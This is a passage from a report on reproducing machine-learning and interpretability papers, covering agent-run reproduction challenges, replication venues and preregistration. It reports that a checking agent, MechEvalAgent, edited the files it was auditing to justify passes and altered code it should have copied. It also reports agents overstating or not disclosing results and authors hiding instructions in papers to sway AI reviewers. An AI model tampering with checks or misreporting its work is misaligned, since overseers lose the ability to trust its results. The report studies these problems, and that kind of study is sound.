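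| Hugging Face challenge | 2,226, chosen by participants | Paper fully reproduced | 12% |
| SAI | 105 oral papers | More than 40% of claims reproduced | 32% |
| SAI | 105 oral papers | More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8% |
| AuditOwl | 100, chosen at random | Code found for every traced result | 8% |

The choice of what to count could produce most of this range by itself. Suppose every paper makes five claims, and an agent has a 60% chance of reproducing each one, independently of the others. It will reproduce at least one claim in 99% of papers, more than 40% of the claims in 68% of papers, and more than 80% of the claims in only 8%. Counting individual claims instead of papers would give 60% for the same results.

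Counting claims requires judgement. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, an agent matched all 158 targets it had set itself in twelve runs over four papers, but it split the same paper into different targets on repeated runs. Abid reports 35,908 claims for the Hugging Face challenge, or 16 per paper. The logbooks of the two leading entrants contained only about five claims each, so the total probably includes repeat counts of claims that were attempted more than once, or claims from papers that nobody tested.

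Reproduction rates also depend on how untested claims are counted. The median paper that SAI tried to reproduce scored 28–30% when unrun experiments counted against it. Leaving out experiments that SAI had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for raised the median to 42–50%. The lower figure better reflects how much an outsider can verify, while the higher one better reflects how often a completed experiment matches the paper.

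Reproduction rates also depend on which data the checkers start from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 human teams that checked 64 articles from that journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they also had to reconstruct how the data had been cleaned and what had been excluded. Similarly, an interpretability paper that released its saved activations, but not the code that selected the prompts, would look reproducible only if the check started from the activations.

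Other rules make success easier. The Hugging Face challenge let participants replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, provided the model was not the paper's own contribution. That is closer to replication, and a failure could mean only that the two models differ. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), human reviewers found a good match for every plot the agent produced within its budget, but this excludes failed runs. Authors in that audit could also clarify or revise their work afterwards, whereas an outside auditor may record a missing file as a failure even if the authors would have supplied it on request.

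### Contradictory verdicts

A forum user rebuilt the Hugging Face challenge's leaderboard from public data in a reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second. One language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook. For 405 claims from 240 papers, it had accepted both one participant's verification and another's falsification. ProCreations had falsified 267 claims, and 142 of these counted as verified in someone else's logbook.

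One such claim was a mathematical result about a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint in 60 configurations and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four smaller values, found a mismatch near the endpoint and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each conclusion fitted the evidence in its logbook. A majority vote wouldn't settle such a dispute, since one valid counterexample refutes a general statement no matter how many cases agree with it.

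Abid reports that later review disproved some of the claimed falsifications, and that some short experiments missed counterexamples that appeared only in longer runs. The confirmed errors are therefore better evidence than the raw count of falsified claims.

A falsified claim may be a minor slip. ProCreations' *Falsification logbook* rejects all six claims from a paper on relational reasoning in language models, using only the paper's own tables and figures and without running a model. The paper described a fall in accuracy of 39.7 percentage points as a fall of 39.7%, when the relative fall was about 60%. The wording was wrong, but accuracy did fall. Another rejection received the same credit on the leaderboard, although in that case the recalculated figures reverse the ranking that the paper reports for small inputs, which would change a conclusion.

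Hugging Face's (2026) rules gave two points for a full verification or falsification, one for a toy test and none for an inconclusive result. This rewarded participants for covering many papers and reaching definite verdicts, much as conferences reward researchers for many papers with definite findings. The top two entrants had 363 and 352 scoring logbooks, or about 19 each per day of the challenge, and the judge marked 91% and 83% of their claims as verified. They may have chosen easier papers or used better agents, but nobody could have examined that many papers closely. Hugging Face staff checked the winners' logbooks before awarding prizes.

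The organisers also had commercial interests. Hugging Face rents out computing power, and it instructed agents to run substantial experiments on its machines and publish the results on its site, although it gave some participants free credits. Separate prizes went to the best reproductions made with alphaXiv's tool. SAI is developing an automated reviewer, so it benefits from evidence that human reviewers miss problems. These interests don't show that the organisers' figures are wrong, but they increase the value of independent checks of the individual findings, like the one Iversen and colleagues arranged for AuditOwl.

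### Checking interpretability research

None of the three large efforts appears to have published results by subfield. Such a breakdown could help separate the effects of incentives from those of the subject's difficulty. ICML authors in every subfield face much the same review process, so if interpretability papers reproduced worse than the rest, the cause would more likely be the subject or its research practices than conference incentives. A similar reproduction rate would be less informative, because reproduction would not catch the problems most specific to interpretability.

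The challenge logbooks are public, but sorting them by topic would require reading them. The one by JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, covers a paper on what happens when developers train a model against a deception probe. The experiment gave five maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved two. It involved no probe and no training. The logbook marks three of the paper's claims as inconclusive but calls the other two consistent with the results at toy scale, partly because of how long the answers were. "Toy" accurately describes the scale, but using more maths problems would not have tested the claims either.

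*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a checker built specifically for mechanistic interpretability research. Tan, the co-founder of SAI, is a co-author. MechEvalAgent uses yes-or-no checks to assess whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the findings carry over to new data or another model. The team tried it on 30 research projects, only ten of which came from human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20. In half of these, the agents tried to repeat published findings, and in the other half they explored open questions.

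Three authors answered the same checklist by hand, with one person assigned to each project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent more than 80% of the time. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and reported 51 more. Agreement averaged only about 45% for versions of the agent that could not run the code, which suggests that reading a paper and its code is a poor substitute for running it. A human check took 2.2 hours on average, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human ones.

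Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run, whereas the human evaluators answered only once. If each run wrongly fails a sound item 10% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will do so about 27% of the time. The human evaluators rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, so many of the extra problems are probably real, but they were rating their own system.

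More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. A single broken file or missing package could cause a failure, so this does not mean that 90% of the findings were irreproducible. Some failures were errors that an AI researcher fixed a few steps later. The human-written projects had similar faults. One lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

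The AI-generated projects also contained some bad science. One agent tried to repeat the work on the circuit for choosing a name, where the original researchers reported 87% faithfulness. Its own circuit scored −4.2%, yet it concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, possibly because it remembered the published answer. In another project, an agent measured a correlation of 0.66 using only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72. The human evaluator missed the undisclosed choice, but another evaluator caught an error that MechEvalAgent missed, in which a neuron's score was reported as covering several tasks but came from only one task.

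In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that it could justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts mostly stopped it, and the researchers also restricted its access to files and monitored them for changes. The agent also sometimes altered code that it should have copied exactly. Bai and colleagues cite cases in which authors hid instructions in their papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers. Running the code makes an evaluation less dependent on what a paper claims, but an agent still has to read the paper to know what to test.

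In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used reproduction to evaluate AI agents. Their system, also called Mechanist, uses agents to propose and test hypotheses about how AI models work. They had it reproduce 16 existing papers, compared it with Claude Code and an earlier AI research system, and asked human experts and Claude Opus 5 to grade the experiments. Mechanist was the most reliable of the three. A failed reproduction counted against the agent, whereas in SAI's study it counted against the paper.

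A single failed reproduction does not show whether the agent or the paper was at fault. If several agents fail on the same paper in the same way, but succeed on others of similar difficulty, the paper is the more likely cause. Testing agents on papers that skilled people have reproduced would show how often the agents fail on sound work.

### When the number matches

Mechanist also produces new interpretability claims, which others will have to check. In Pythia-1B, a small open language model, it identified an attention head that supposedly helps the model report what other people believe. For example, a prompt might state that James thinks a football final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey, and ask where James thinks it is. Setting this head's output to zero reduced accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed,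 so the intervention had not simply broken the model.

Another agent could rerun the code, get 0.34 and mark the claim as verified. That would confirm the measurement, but no number of reruns could rule out that the head merely copies the city named in the prompt, which could cause a similar drop. Researchers would need prompts on which the two explanations predict different answers, such as prompts in which several people hold different beliefs and some of the cities mentioned match nobody's belief.

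Code audits have a similar limit. An audit like AuditOwl's might have caught the apparent threshold mistake in the 2025 deception probe by comparing the paper's description with the code. But it probably would not have found the probe's false alarms on truthful answers, because that requires new examples.

MechEvalAgent's checks on new data and other models come closest to testing an interpretation. But when a new model differed greatly in size from the original, the agent sometimes checked only whether the new model's early layers played a similar role, and human experts did not accept this as evidence that the finding generalised.

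## Replication tracks and venues for negative results

Designing a test that can decide between two explanations may take months, and researchers need somewhere to publish the result even if it confirms the original claim. Machine-learning conferences have tried several ways to give credit for this work.

### From class exercise to NeurIPS track

Joelle Pineau launched the first Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. For the NeurIPS 2019 edition, they signed up to check 173 papers, 92% more than in the previous one, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). NeurIPS reviewers assessed the reports and chose a small number for ReScience, a journal that publishes reproductions of computational research. Later reports followed a template that covered what was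 easy and what was difficult. *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* (2023) used 70 of these reports to study how much effort a reproduction takes.

The University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge, and its students wrote 9 of the 23 reports accepted in the 2020–2021 edition. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) says that reviewers liked teams from the course that went beyond rerunning the experiments, but rejected some reports for reproducing only a fraction of the original work or for offering no new insights. A plain confirmation could therefore be hard to publish even in a venue for reproductions.

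NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that machine learning's usual emphasis on novelty does not reward reproducibility studies, so the organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge have gradually increased the credit researchers get for them. In 2023 they moved publication from ReScience to TMLR, a better-known journal within machine learning. They held a separate conference at Princeton in 2025, and the challenge is now an official track of NeurIPS 2026.

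Anyone may enter the MLRC track, but TMLR must first fully review and accept the study. The authors or a TMLR area chair can then put the paper forward, and the MLRC committee checks that it fits the track and decides whether it gets a talk or a poster. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations, partial replications and failed replications. Selected papers are published in TMLR with a reproducibility certification and presented in Sydney, but they do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

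The new official track mainly makes the work more visible. NeurIPS already had a Journal Track, which features 88 papers in 2026, 64 of them from TMLR, and the challenge's papers appeared through a similar arrangement in 2022 and 2023. With the new track, NeurIPS does not have to find more reviewers, and the journal's decision does not depend on a conference deadline.

The certification also doesn't guarantee that outsiders did the checking. In May, TMLR (2026) certified a study of what makes a family of AI planning systems succeed. Its authors include Yann LeCun, who proposed the design those systems are based on.

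### A challenge for interpretability

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, set up a reproducibility challenge on interpretability for its meeting in Budapest on 28 October 2026. The challenge had four themes, each of which would have suited a test from one of the earlier cases.

| Theme | What participants examine | A test of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Whether the result holds against simple or better-tuned alternatives | Comparing SAE steering with prompting |
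| Ablation | Which parts of a method produce its success | Finding hidden knowledge without the consistency loss |
| Generalizability | Whether the result holds for other models, tasks or tools | Trying a deception probe on ten datasets |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | Whether other measures, or human judges, agree | Scoring the circuit for choosing a name in several ways |

In BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers*, the organisers acknowledge that incremental work is usually hard to publish. They asked for papers of up to six pages, with controls such as random baselines, and reviewers assessed them without seeing the authors' names. Researchers present accepted papers at the workshop, which usually brings less prestige than a main-conference paper. But six pages are enough for many of the easy checks that the original researchers left out, and the reviewers know the methods.

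The organisers of the BlackboxNLP challenge include Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who showed that a better choice of features makes SAEs much better at steering. The challenge page cites their paper as an example of how a method can recover from a negative result. The organisers welcome negative results but say they want to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity. They do not appear to have published a list of accepted papers, so it is too early to judge the challenge's results.

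### Places for results that did not work

NeurIPS 2026 asked authors in its main track to choose a contribution type, and one option was "Negative Results". Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently for each. This route offers the most credit, because an accepted paper is an ordinary NeurIPS paper, but submissions must still meet a high standard of significance and originality. The two examples NeurIPS gives are a proof that several standards of fairness cannot all be met at once and a 2016 paper showing that the accepted explanations of why neural networks work on new data were inadequate.

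Few null results can meet that standard. If eight groups look for a deception direction and fail, their results will seem unimportant until someone else's positive result becomes well known. The first group to report a failure after that might have a significant paper, but the other seven groups' results would no longer be original. The category therefore helps people who overturn a popular belief and does little about ordinary publication bias.

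Workshops set a lower bar. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which held its seventh edition in 2026, takes papers of up to four pages and runs its own review. It welcomes findings such as trivial baselines that work suspiciously well and results that change with the random starting values. If another venue has rejected a paper, its authors may send the organisers the old reviews, which the new reviewers do not see. For 2026, the organisers planned joint sessions for researchers with negative results and those who had reported the original positive ones.

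Software engineering has conference tracks for replications and negative results. ICPC's *Call for Papers*, for a 2027 conference on how people understand programs, invites both. ISSRE's *Call for Papers*, for a conference on software reliability, lets researchers who have published a paper describe, in up to five pages, the sound approaches that failed along the way. A similar option in interpretability would let a team that had published a successful probe report the layers and datasets on which it failed. Researchers can already report such failures in an appendix, but few do, and a separate publication would give them a reason to.

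### The proposal for a refutations track

In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the largest conferences should go further. They point out that these conferences have no regular way to correct a published paper and cannot force its authors to withdraw it. ICLR allows public comments during review, but few people see them. Critics who turn to blogs or social media get attention without independent review, and the outcome of a dispute there may depend on who has more followers.

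Under the proposal, researchers could submit critiques of other people's papers or their own. Reviewers would check that a critique was rigorous and constructive, and that it addressed a central claim of an influential paper. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections. The track would also cover results that reproduce perfectly but do not support the paper's interpretation of them, which is often the problem in interpretability.

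NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 position paper track. A year later, the conference added a reproducibility track, which does part of what they asked for but doesn't link critiques to the original papers.

### A worked example

To show what a submission might look like, three of the proposal's authors examined min-p, a method for generating text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one. Top-p, a common sampler, picks from only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 90%. Min-p drops any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 40%, min-p drops every token below 4%.

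Min-p's inventors reported that it made text better and more varied, especially at high temperatures, which make a model's choices more random. Their paper had the 18th highest review score at ICLR 2025, and the conference chose it for a talk.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors. The original paper had not mentioned a third of the ratings, which were for basic sampling, a method with no cut-off. The inventors had also pooled all the ratings for min-p and top-p into one statistical test, including a condition in which top-p had a badly chosen setting. Schaeffer and colleagues left out that condition and ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with basic sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the usual 5% level, but in only one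 after a correction for the number of tests.

These ratings cannot establish the critics' conclusion that min-p does not improve quality or diversity. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. If it made no difference, only 0.6 of the 12 tests would be significant by chance, on average. The same 53 people supplied all the ratings, so the tests are not independent, and chance could skew several of them at once. Still, the data also fit a modest advantage that the study was too small to confirm. But the ratings do not support the inventors' claim that min-p was consistently better.

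The critics' point about tuning is stronger. In one evaluation, the inventors tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling, so min-p had more chances of a lucky high score. The critics tested the samplers on school maths problems, with the same number of settings for each, and found little difference for most models. The inventors replied that the critics had used the wrong prompt format for many of the models. The critics had copied that format from the inventors' notebook, but they reran everything, and min-p then came out ahead on two models.

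This comparison uses each sampler's best score at any temperature, so it could miss an advantage that exists only at high temperatures. The critics reply that in a second study by the inventors, min-p's advantages appeared in conditions where the text was worse anyway. Someone who needs a high temperature for another reason might still prefer min-p.

Reviewers could have caught at least one problem with a quick search. Min-p's inventors had written that about 50,000 GitHub repositories used the method, a figure they got by searching the site for "min-p". Schaeffer (2025) recounts in a blog post that a reviewer and the area chair both treated the figure as evidence of the paper's impact. The inventors withdrew it and added the missing ratings after the conference had accepted the paper, when reviewers no longer checked changes.

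### Objections and replies

One objection to a separate track is that conferences already publish important critiques. For example, Schaeffer's refutation of some well-known work on artificial neural networks and the brain appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers who don't care about the original paper won't care about its refutation, and that other reviewers may have ties to the original. They admit relying partly on anecdotes. Bowers's complaint that most reviewers misunderstand the value of falsification also came after a rejection. In interpretability, leading conferences have accepted many critiques of popular methods, but nobody knows how many they have rejected.

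A refutations track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, perhaps as part of a campaign against a prominent researcher. The proposed criteria and the right of reply should stop the worst of these. However, reviewers would give credit for changing widely held beliefs, which would encourage critics to make their findings sound more decisive. The conclusion about min-p illustrates this risk. Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of one defence against attacks on image classifiers found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of exchange with the original authors to catch such errors.

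Schaeffer and colleagues' answer on reviewers' workload is weaker. They argue that conferences cannot prevent flawed papers by reviewing more carefully, partly because there are too few qualified reviewers. A new track would need reviewers from the same pool, and they would have to understand two papers to check a critique. Schaeffer and colleagues do not estimate how many reviewers the track would need. The MLRC leaves reviewing to TMLR, but TMLR has had to limit submissions.

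A separate track might also look second-rate. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, again because existing incentives did not encourage enough of that work. But a new track would not remove the personal risk of criticising colleagues. In the blog post, Schaeffer hesitates to thank helpers by name because critics have much to lose and almost nothing to gain personally. After the 2022 refutation appeared, more than a dozen people wrote privately to say they had also failed to replicate the same work. At least in that case, the negative results already existed, and publishing one prompted other people to share theirs.

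### Do such venues change anything?

The growth of the challenge suggests that more people will check papers if they have somewhere to report the results, although students in the Amsterdam course were also working for grades. No study appears to have tested whether researchers are more careful when they know others may try to replicate their work.

There is slightly more evidence about citations. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that papers that replicate get more citations or about the same number, depending on the data. This counts against the worry that unreliable work attracts more attention, but it does not show that a published failure to replicate reduces a paper's citations. Schaeffer and colleagues give two discouraging examples. A critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Doc2Vec, a method for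 representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two inventors has publicly said the other's results were not reproducible.

Citation counts are a poor measure of whether researchers took a negative result into account, because they may cite a paper while warning readers about it. For instance, the researchers who later applied ROME to another kind of language model also cited the critique by Hase and colleagues and changed their tests accordingly. A better study could compare how papers are cited before and after a failed replication with how similar papers that nobody had tested are cited, and include a review of what the citing researchers wrote.

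Another option is to show the result of a check next to the paper. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes that conferences and journals add badges to papers after publication, one for reproduction and one for replication. The replication badge would require a new implementation written from the paper's description, not an AI agent's translation of the original code. The distinction matters more now that agents can rerun code in bulk, as they did in Hugging Face's challenge. But neither badge would show that the paper's interpretation of its results is correct.

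### Missing replications in AI safety

The NeurIPS track covers studies of papers published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals from 2025 onwards. This includes SAEBench but excludes ROME, the circuit for choosing a name and the method for finding hidden knowledge, which all date from 2022. It also excludes claims published only on the web, such as Anthropic's SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet and Google DeepMind's negative results. The most prestigious replication venue therefore excludes some of the interpretability claims most relevant to safety. BlackboxNLP's broader call for reproductions of "established interpretability results" may suit them better.

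AI safety researchers replicate each other's work but may never write it up. In an online discussion of why the field has so few replications, one participant described repeating an experiment in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. The participant removed every training example that used a particular command for opening a file to all users, and the model still misbehaved. The result ruled out one simple explanation, but the participant posted it only as a comment on Twitter. The same person later replicated parts of another safety paper in three hours on the day it came out, and again posted the result on Twitter.

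Another participant, who had rewritten other researchers' circuit experiments from scratch, suspected that many AI safety papers contain important bugs that nobody notices. Rewriting the code can expose these bugs but brings little reward. This participant did it mostly because it helped in building a software library. A six-page workshop paper would be some reward for such work and would also suit the three-hour replications.

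Claims about closed models are harder to replicate. BlackboxNLP's participants can repeat an experiment on Llama or Gemma but not on Claude 3 Sonnet, and a failed replication on an open model would not refute a claim about Claude. A new track cannot settle such a claim unless the model's developer runs the disputed test or gives outside researchers access.

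## Preregistration and standards of reporting

Replication tracks address claims after publication, whereas preregistration has researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they know the results. Psychologists have used preregistration long enough to gather some evidence about its effects, but machine-learning researchers have barely tried it.

### Committing to a plan

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypothesis, the data they will use, the rules for excluding data, the analysis, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. They deposit this plan in a public archive, which records the date, and then run the study. They may still change the analysis or follow up a surprising result, but they have to say so, and readers can compare the paper with the plan. Preregistration limits analytic flexibility, but it does not prevent publication bias, because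 a journal can still reject a null result or the researchers can decide not to write it up.

A registered report addresses both problems by moving peer review forward:

1. The researchers submit an introduction and detailed methods, including the planned analysis, before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers judge the question and the method, and may ask for changes such as an extra control.
3. The journal either rejects the plan or accepts it in principle, which commits it to publishing the results however they turn out.
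4. The researchers run the study and add the results, and reviewers check that they followed the plan.

Reviewers who want a random baseline can ask for it at the second step, before the researchers have a result that the baseline could undermine. Publication no longer depends on a positive result, so researchers have less incentive to extract weak positive findings from null results. An editorial in the journal *Neurobiology of Language* argues that they have no such incentive, but this slightly overstates the effect, since a positive result may still bring more citations or a better job.

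Registered reports predate psychology's replication crisis. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace a prototype to the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where Martin Johnson introduced it in the mid-1970s. They compared registered and ordinary reports from 17 years of the journal and found circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable research practices.

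### Evidence from psychology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. On average, the effects in the replications were half as large as those in the original studies.

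A success rate near 36% could arise if every original effect was real but exaggerated, or if just over a third were real at full size and the rest were false. For example, a replication large enough to detect an effect of the published size 90% of the time will detect an effect half that size only about 37% of the time. These figures therefore do not mean that 64% of the findings were false. The project measured how unreliable the literature was and did not test a remedy.

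In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) took all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 and checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each. For comparison, they searched 633 journals for papers that reported testing a hypothesis and randomly sampled 152 of them. *Preregistration in practice* cites two similar comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, which counted registered reports together with other preregistered studies.

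| Comparison | Positive results, registered or preregistered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |

A 96% rate of positive results is very hard to reach with honest reporting. If studies detected real effects 80% of the time, only 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. A 44% rate is close to what honest reporting would produce if half the hypotheses were true and 5% of tests of false hypotheses also gave positive results (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%).

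The comparisons cannot show how much of the difference the format caused, because researchers chose which format to use. Those who chose registered reports may have been more careful, or may have used them for hypotheses they already doubted. Many direct replications test such hypotheses, although Scheel and colleagues found nearly as large a difference after excluding replications. The gap also ranges from 15 to 52 percentage points, depending on which studies one compares. A lower share of positive results does not establish that the remaining ones are true, and testing that would require replicating both kinds of study.

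*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity, although researchers sometimes worry that registered reports will be dull. This comparison has the same weakness, but half of the pairs shared a lead or corresponding author or a journal.

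### A retracted success story

One prominent study, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), seemed to show that preregistration and similar practices make findings replicate. Four laboratories developed 16 new findings, using large samples, preregistration and open methods, and then repeated each other's studies. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded. The 17 authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

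*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer led to an investigation of more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing the data, and had misstated which hypotheses the project was designed to test.

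In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the investigation. The paper's "original discoveries" were sometimes the pilot studies and sometimes the larger studies that followed them, so it was unclear what the replication rate measured. The paper also claimed that the laboratories had preregistered the pilots, but Hullman could find only a handful of the preregistrations. Two reviewers had pointed out before publication that details about the pilots were missing.

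The retraction removes some evidence for these practices but isn't evidence against them. Even with perfect records, the study would have lacked a comparison group of laboratories that didn't use the practices. The case does show that a paper can be described as preregistered and pass peer review when the plan doesn't exist. Critics found the problem because the project's files were public and they were willing to spend months reading them. The AI agents that now compare papers with code could probably compare papers with plans too, so such checks would take much less work.

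### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine-learning researchers tried registered reports at two NeurIPS workshops, after a small trial in computer vision. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* describes the 2020 workshop as a full pilot, in which reviewers judged proposals without results. The organisers hoped to publish reasonable ideas that failed, so other groups would not waste time repeating them.

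According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the website for the 2021 workshop, researchers submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September, received decisions on 22 October and presented their plans on 13 December. They had until 7 May 2022 to submit their results. Reviewers then checked that the researchers had made a good-faith attempt to carry out their plans.

The first workshop led to a volume of 23 completed papers, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, none with interpretability in its title. The second workshop accepted ten proposals, including one on evaluating methods that score the importance of input features. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022) edited its proceedings. No later workshop appears to have taken place. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the papers reported negative results, though a count would allow an easy first comparison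 with psychology.

The idea now exists mainly as a proposal. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) suggest splitting conference review into two phases, with a first decision made without the results and a final decision that considers them. This is weaker than a registered report, because reviewers could still reject a paper for its results in the second phase. They offer the proposal as a starting point for discussion and leave a full redesign of peer review to others.

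One obstacle to preregistration is the time it takes, during which a rival could publish the same idea. Researchers in the 2021 workshop waited more than six months between the decision on their proposal and the deadline for results, while ICLR's timetable for its 2027 meeting allows 12 weeks from the submission deadline to decisions.

A bigger problem for preregistration in interpretability is that researchers can often run the experiment before registering it. Someone studying Llama can test a probe in an afternoon and then write a plan that predicts the result, whereas a psychologist has no results until participants are recruited. A dated plan is convincing only if the researchers could not have run the test already, for instance because another team held the test data or the developer had not yet released the model.

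### Ten predictions about one paper

An informal version of preregistration happened in 2024. On 5 May, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and critic of mechanistic interpretability, published ten predictions, each with a probability, about what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would and would not achieve. When the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet appeared later that month, Casper judged that it had done the first three things, all rated above 50%, and none of the other seven, all rated below 50%.

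Casper also scored the paper, adding 1 − *p* for each thing it achieved and subtracting *p* for each it did not, where *p* was the predicted probability. The total was −0.74, which Casper took to mean that the paper had fallen short of expectations. The score equals the number of achievements minus the number expected, so Casper had expected 3.74 and counted three. A shortfall of less than one achievement is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing.

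The list was more useful for separating two claims that readers might otherwise have confused. One prediction was that the paper would demonstrate a useful type of task, and Casper accepted that it had. Another was that it would find and remove a harmful behaviour about as well as other methods could. Casper did not accept that it had done this, because the researchers had compared SAEs with no alternative and had not started from a set of changes chosen in advance. *AxBench* later compared SAEs with other methods for steering. Casper had written down the standard before the paper came out, so nobody could say it was invented afterwards.

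Casper chose the standard and judged the outcome alone. One reader thought showing the method worked on a large model was an important result in itself. The predictions also concerned what researchers would do, not what they would find inside Claude, and Anthropic had not agreed to any of the tests. A laboratory could make a stronger commitment by naming, before it starts work, the simpler method its new one has to beat.

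### A plan for testing a deception probe

A preregistration for an interpretability study could be short. Suppose a team has trained a linear probe on lies it instructed a model to tell, and suspects the probe detects deception in general. The numbers in this example are illustrative, but the team would have to fix its numbers in advance.

| Part of the plan | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
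| Hypothesis | The probe also detects lies that nobody told this model to tell |
| Test data | 500 conversations in which the model has a reason to lie, which a second team collects and labels without seeing any probe scores |
| Fixed choices | One probe, at the layer that does best on the training data, averaging over all tokens of an answer |
| Null model | 99 copies of the model with random weights in every layer but the original word embeddings |
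| Text baseline | A classifier that reads only the words of the conversation |
| Metric | AUC |
| Refuting result | An AUC below 0.70, a p-value above 0.05, or a lead of less than 0.05 over the text baseline |

Each random copy reads the same conversations as the real model, and the team trains and tests a probe on it in the same way, including the choice of layer. The p-value comes from a formula in the appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*:

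p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (1 + number of copies)

If no copy matches the real model, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If five copies match it, p is 0.06 and the hypothesis fails. The copies keep the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, so a probe that only needs to recognise certain words may do well on the copies too.

Suppose the probe gets an AUC of 0.80, the best random copy gets 0.62 and the text baseline gets 0.79. Under this plan the hypothesis fails because the probe barely outperforms the text baseline, though an ordinary paper could report 0.80 as a success. The plan also rules out trying 40 layers on the test data and reporting the best. The plan would not show whether the model uses the direction that the probe found, which would take an intervention, and it would not correct errors in the second team's labels.

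The hypothesis mentions only one model, so a claim about more models would need a plan that covers them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what researchers expect to carry over from one model to another. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same stage of training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied more. A prediction that every model has such a head would therefore be more likely to hold than a prediction that the head is in a particular layer.

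### Exploring and confirming

Many interpretability researchers would object that they rarely have a hypothesis to register. They look inside a network to see what is there, and a fixed plan could stop them from noticing something unexpected. Training an SAE, for example, produces thousands of features that nobody predicted.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, accept that intuition and exploration come first but complain that researchers often stop there. One earlier team had found a single neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers later removed the neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Finding the neuron was a good reason to form a hypothesis about how the network judges sentiment, but it did not test that hypothesis.

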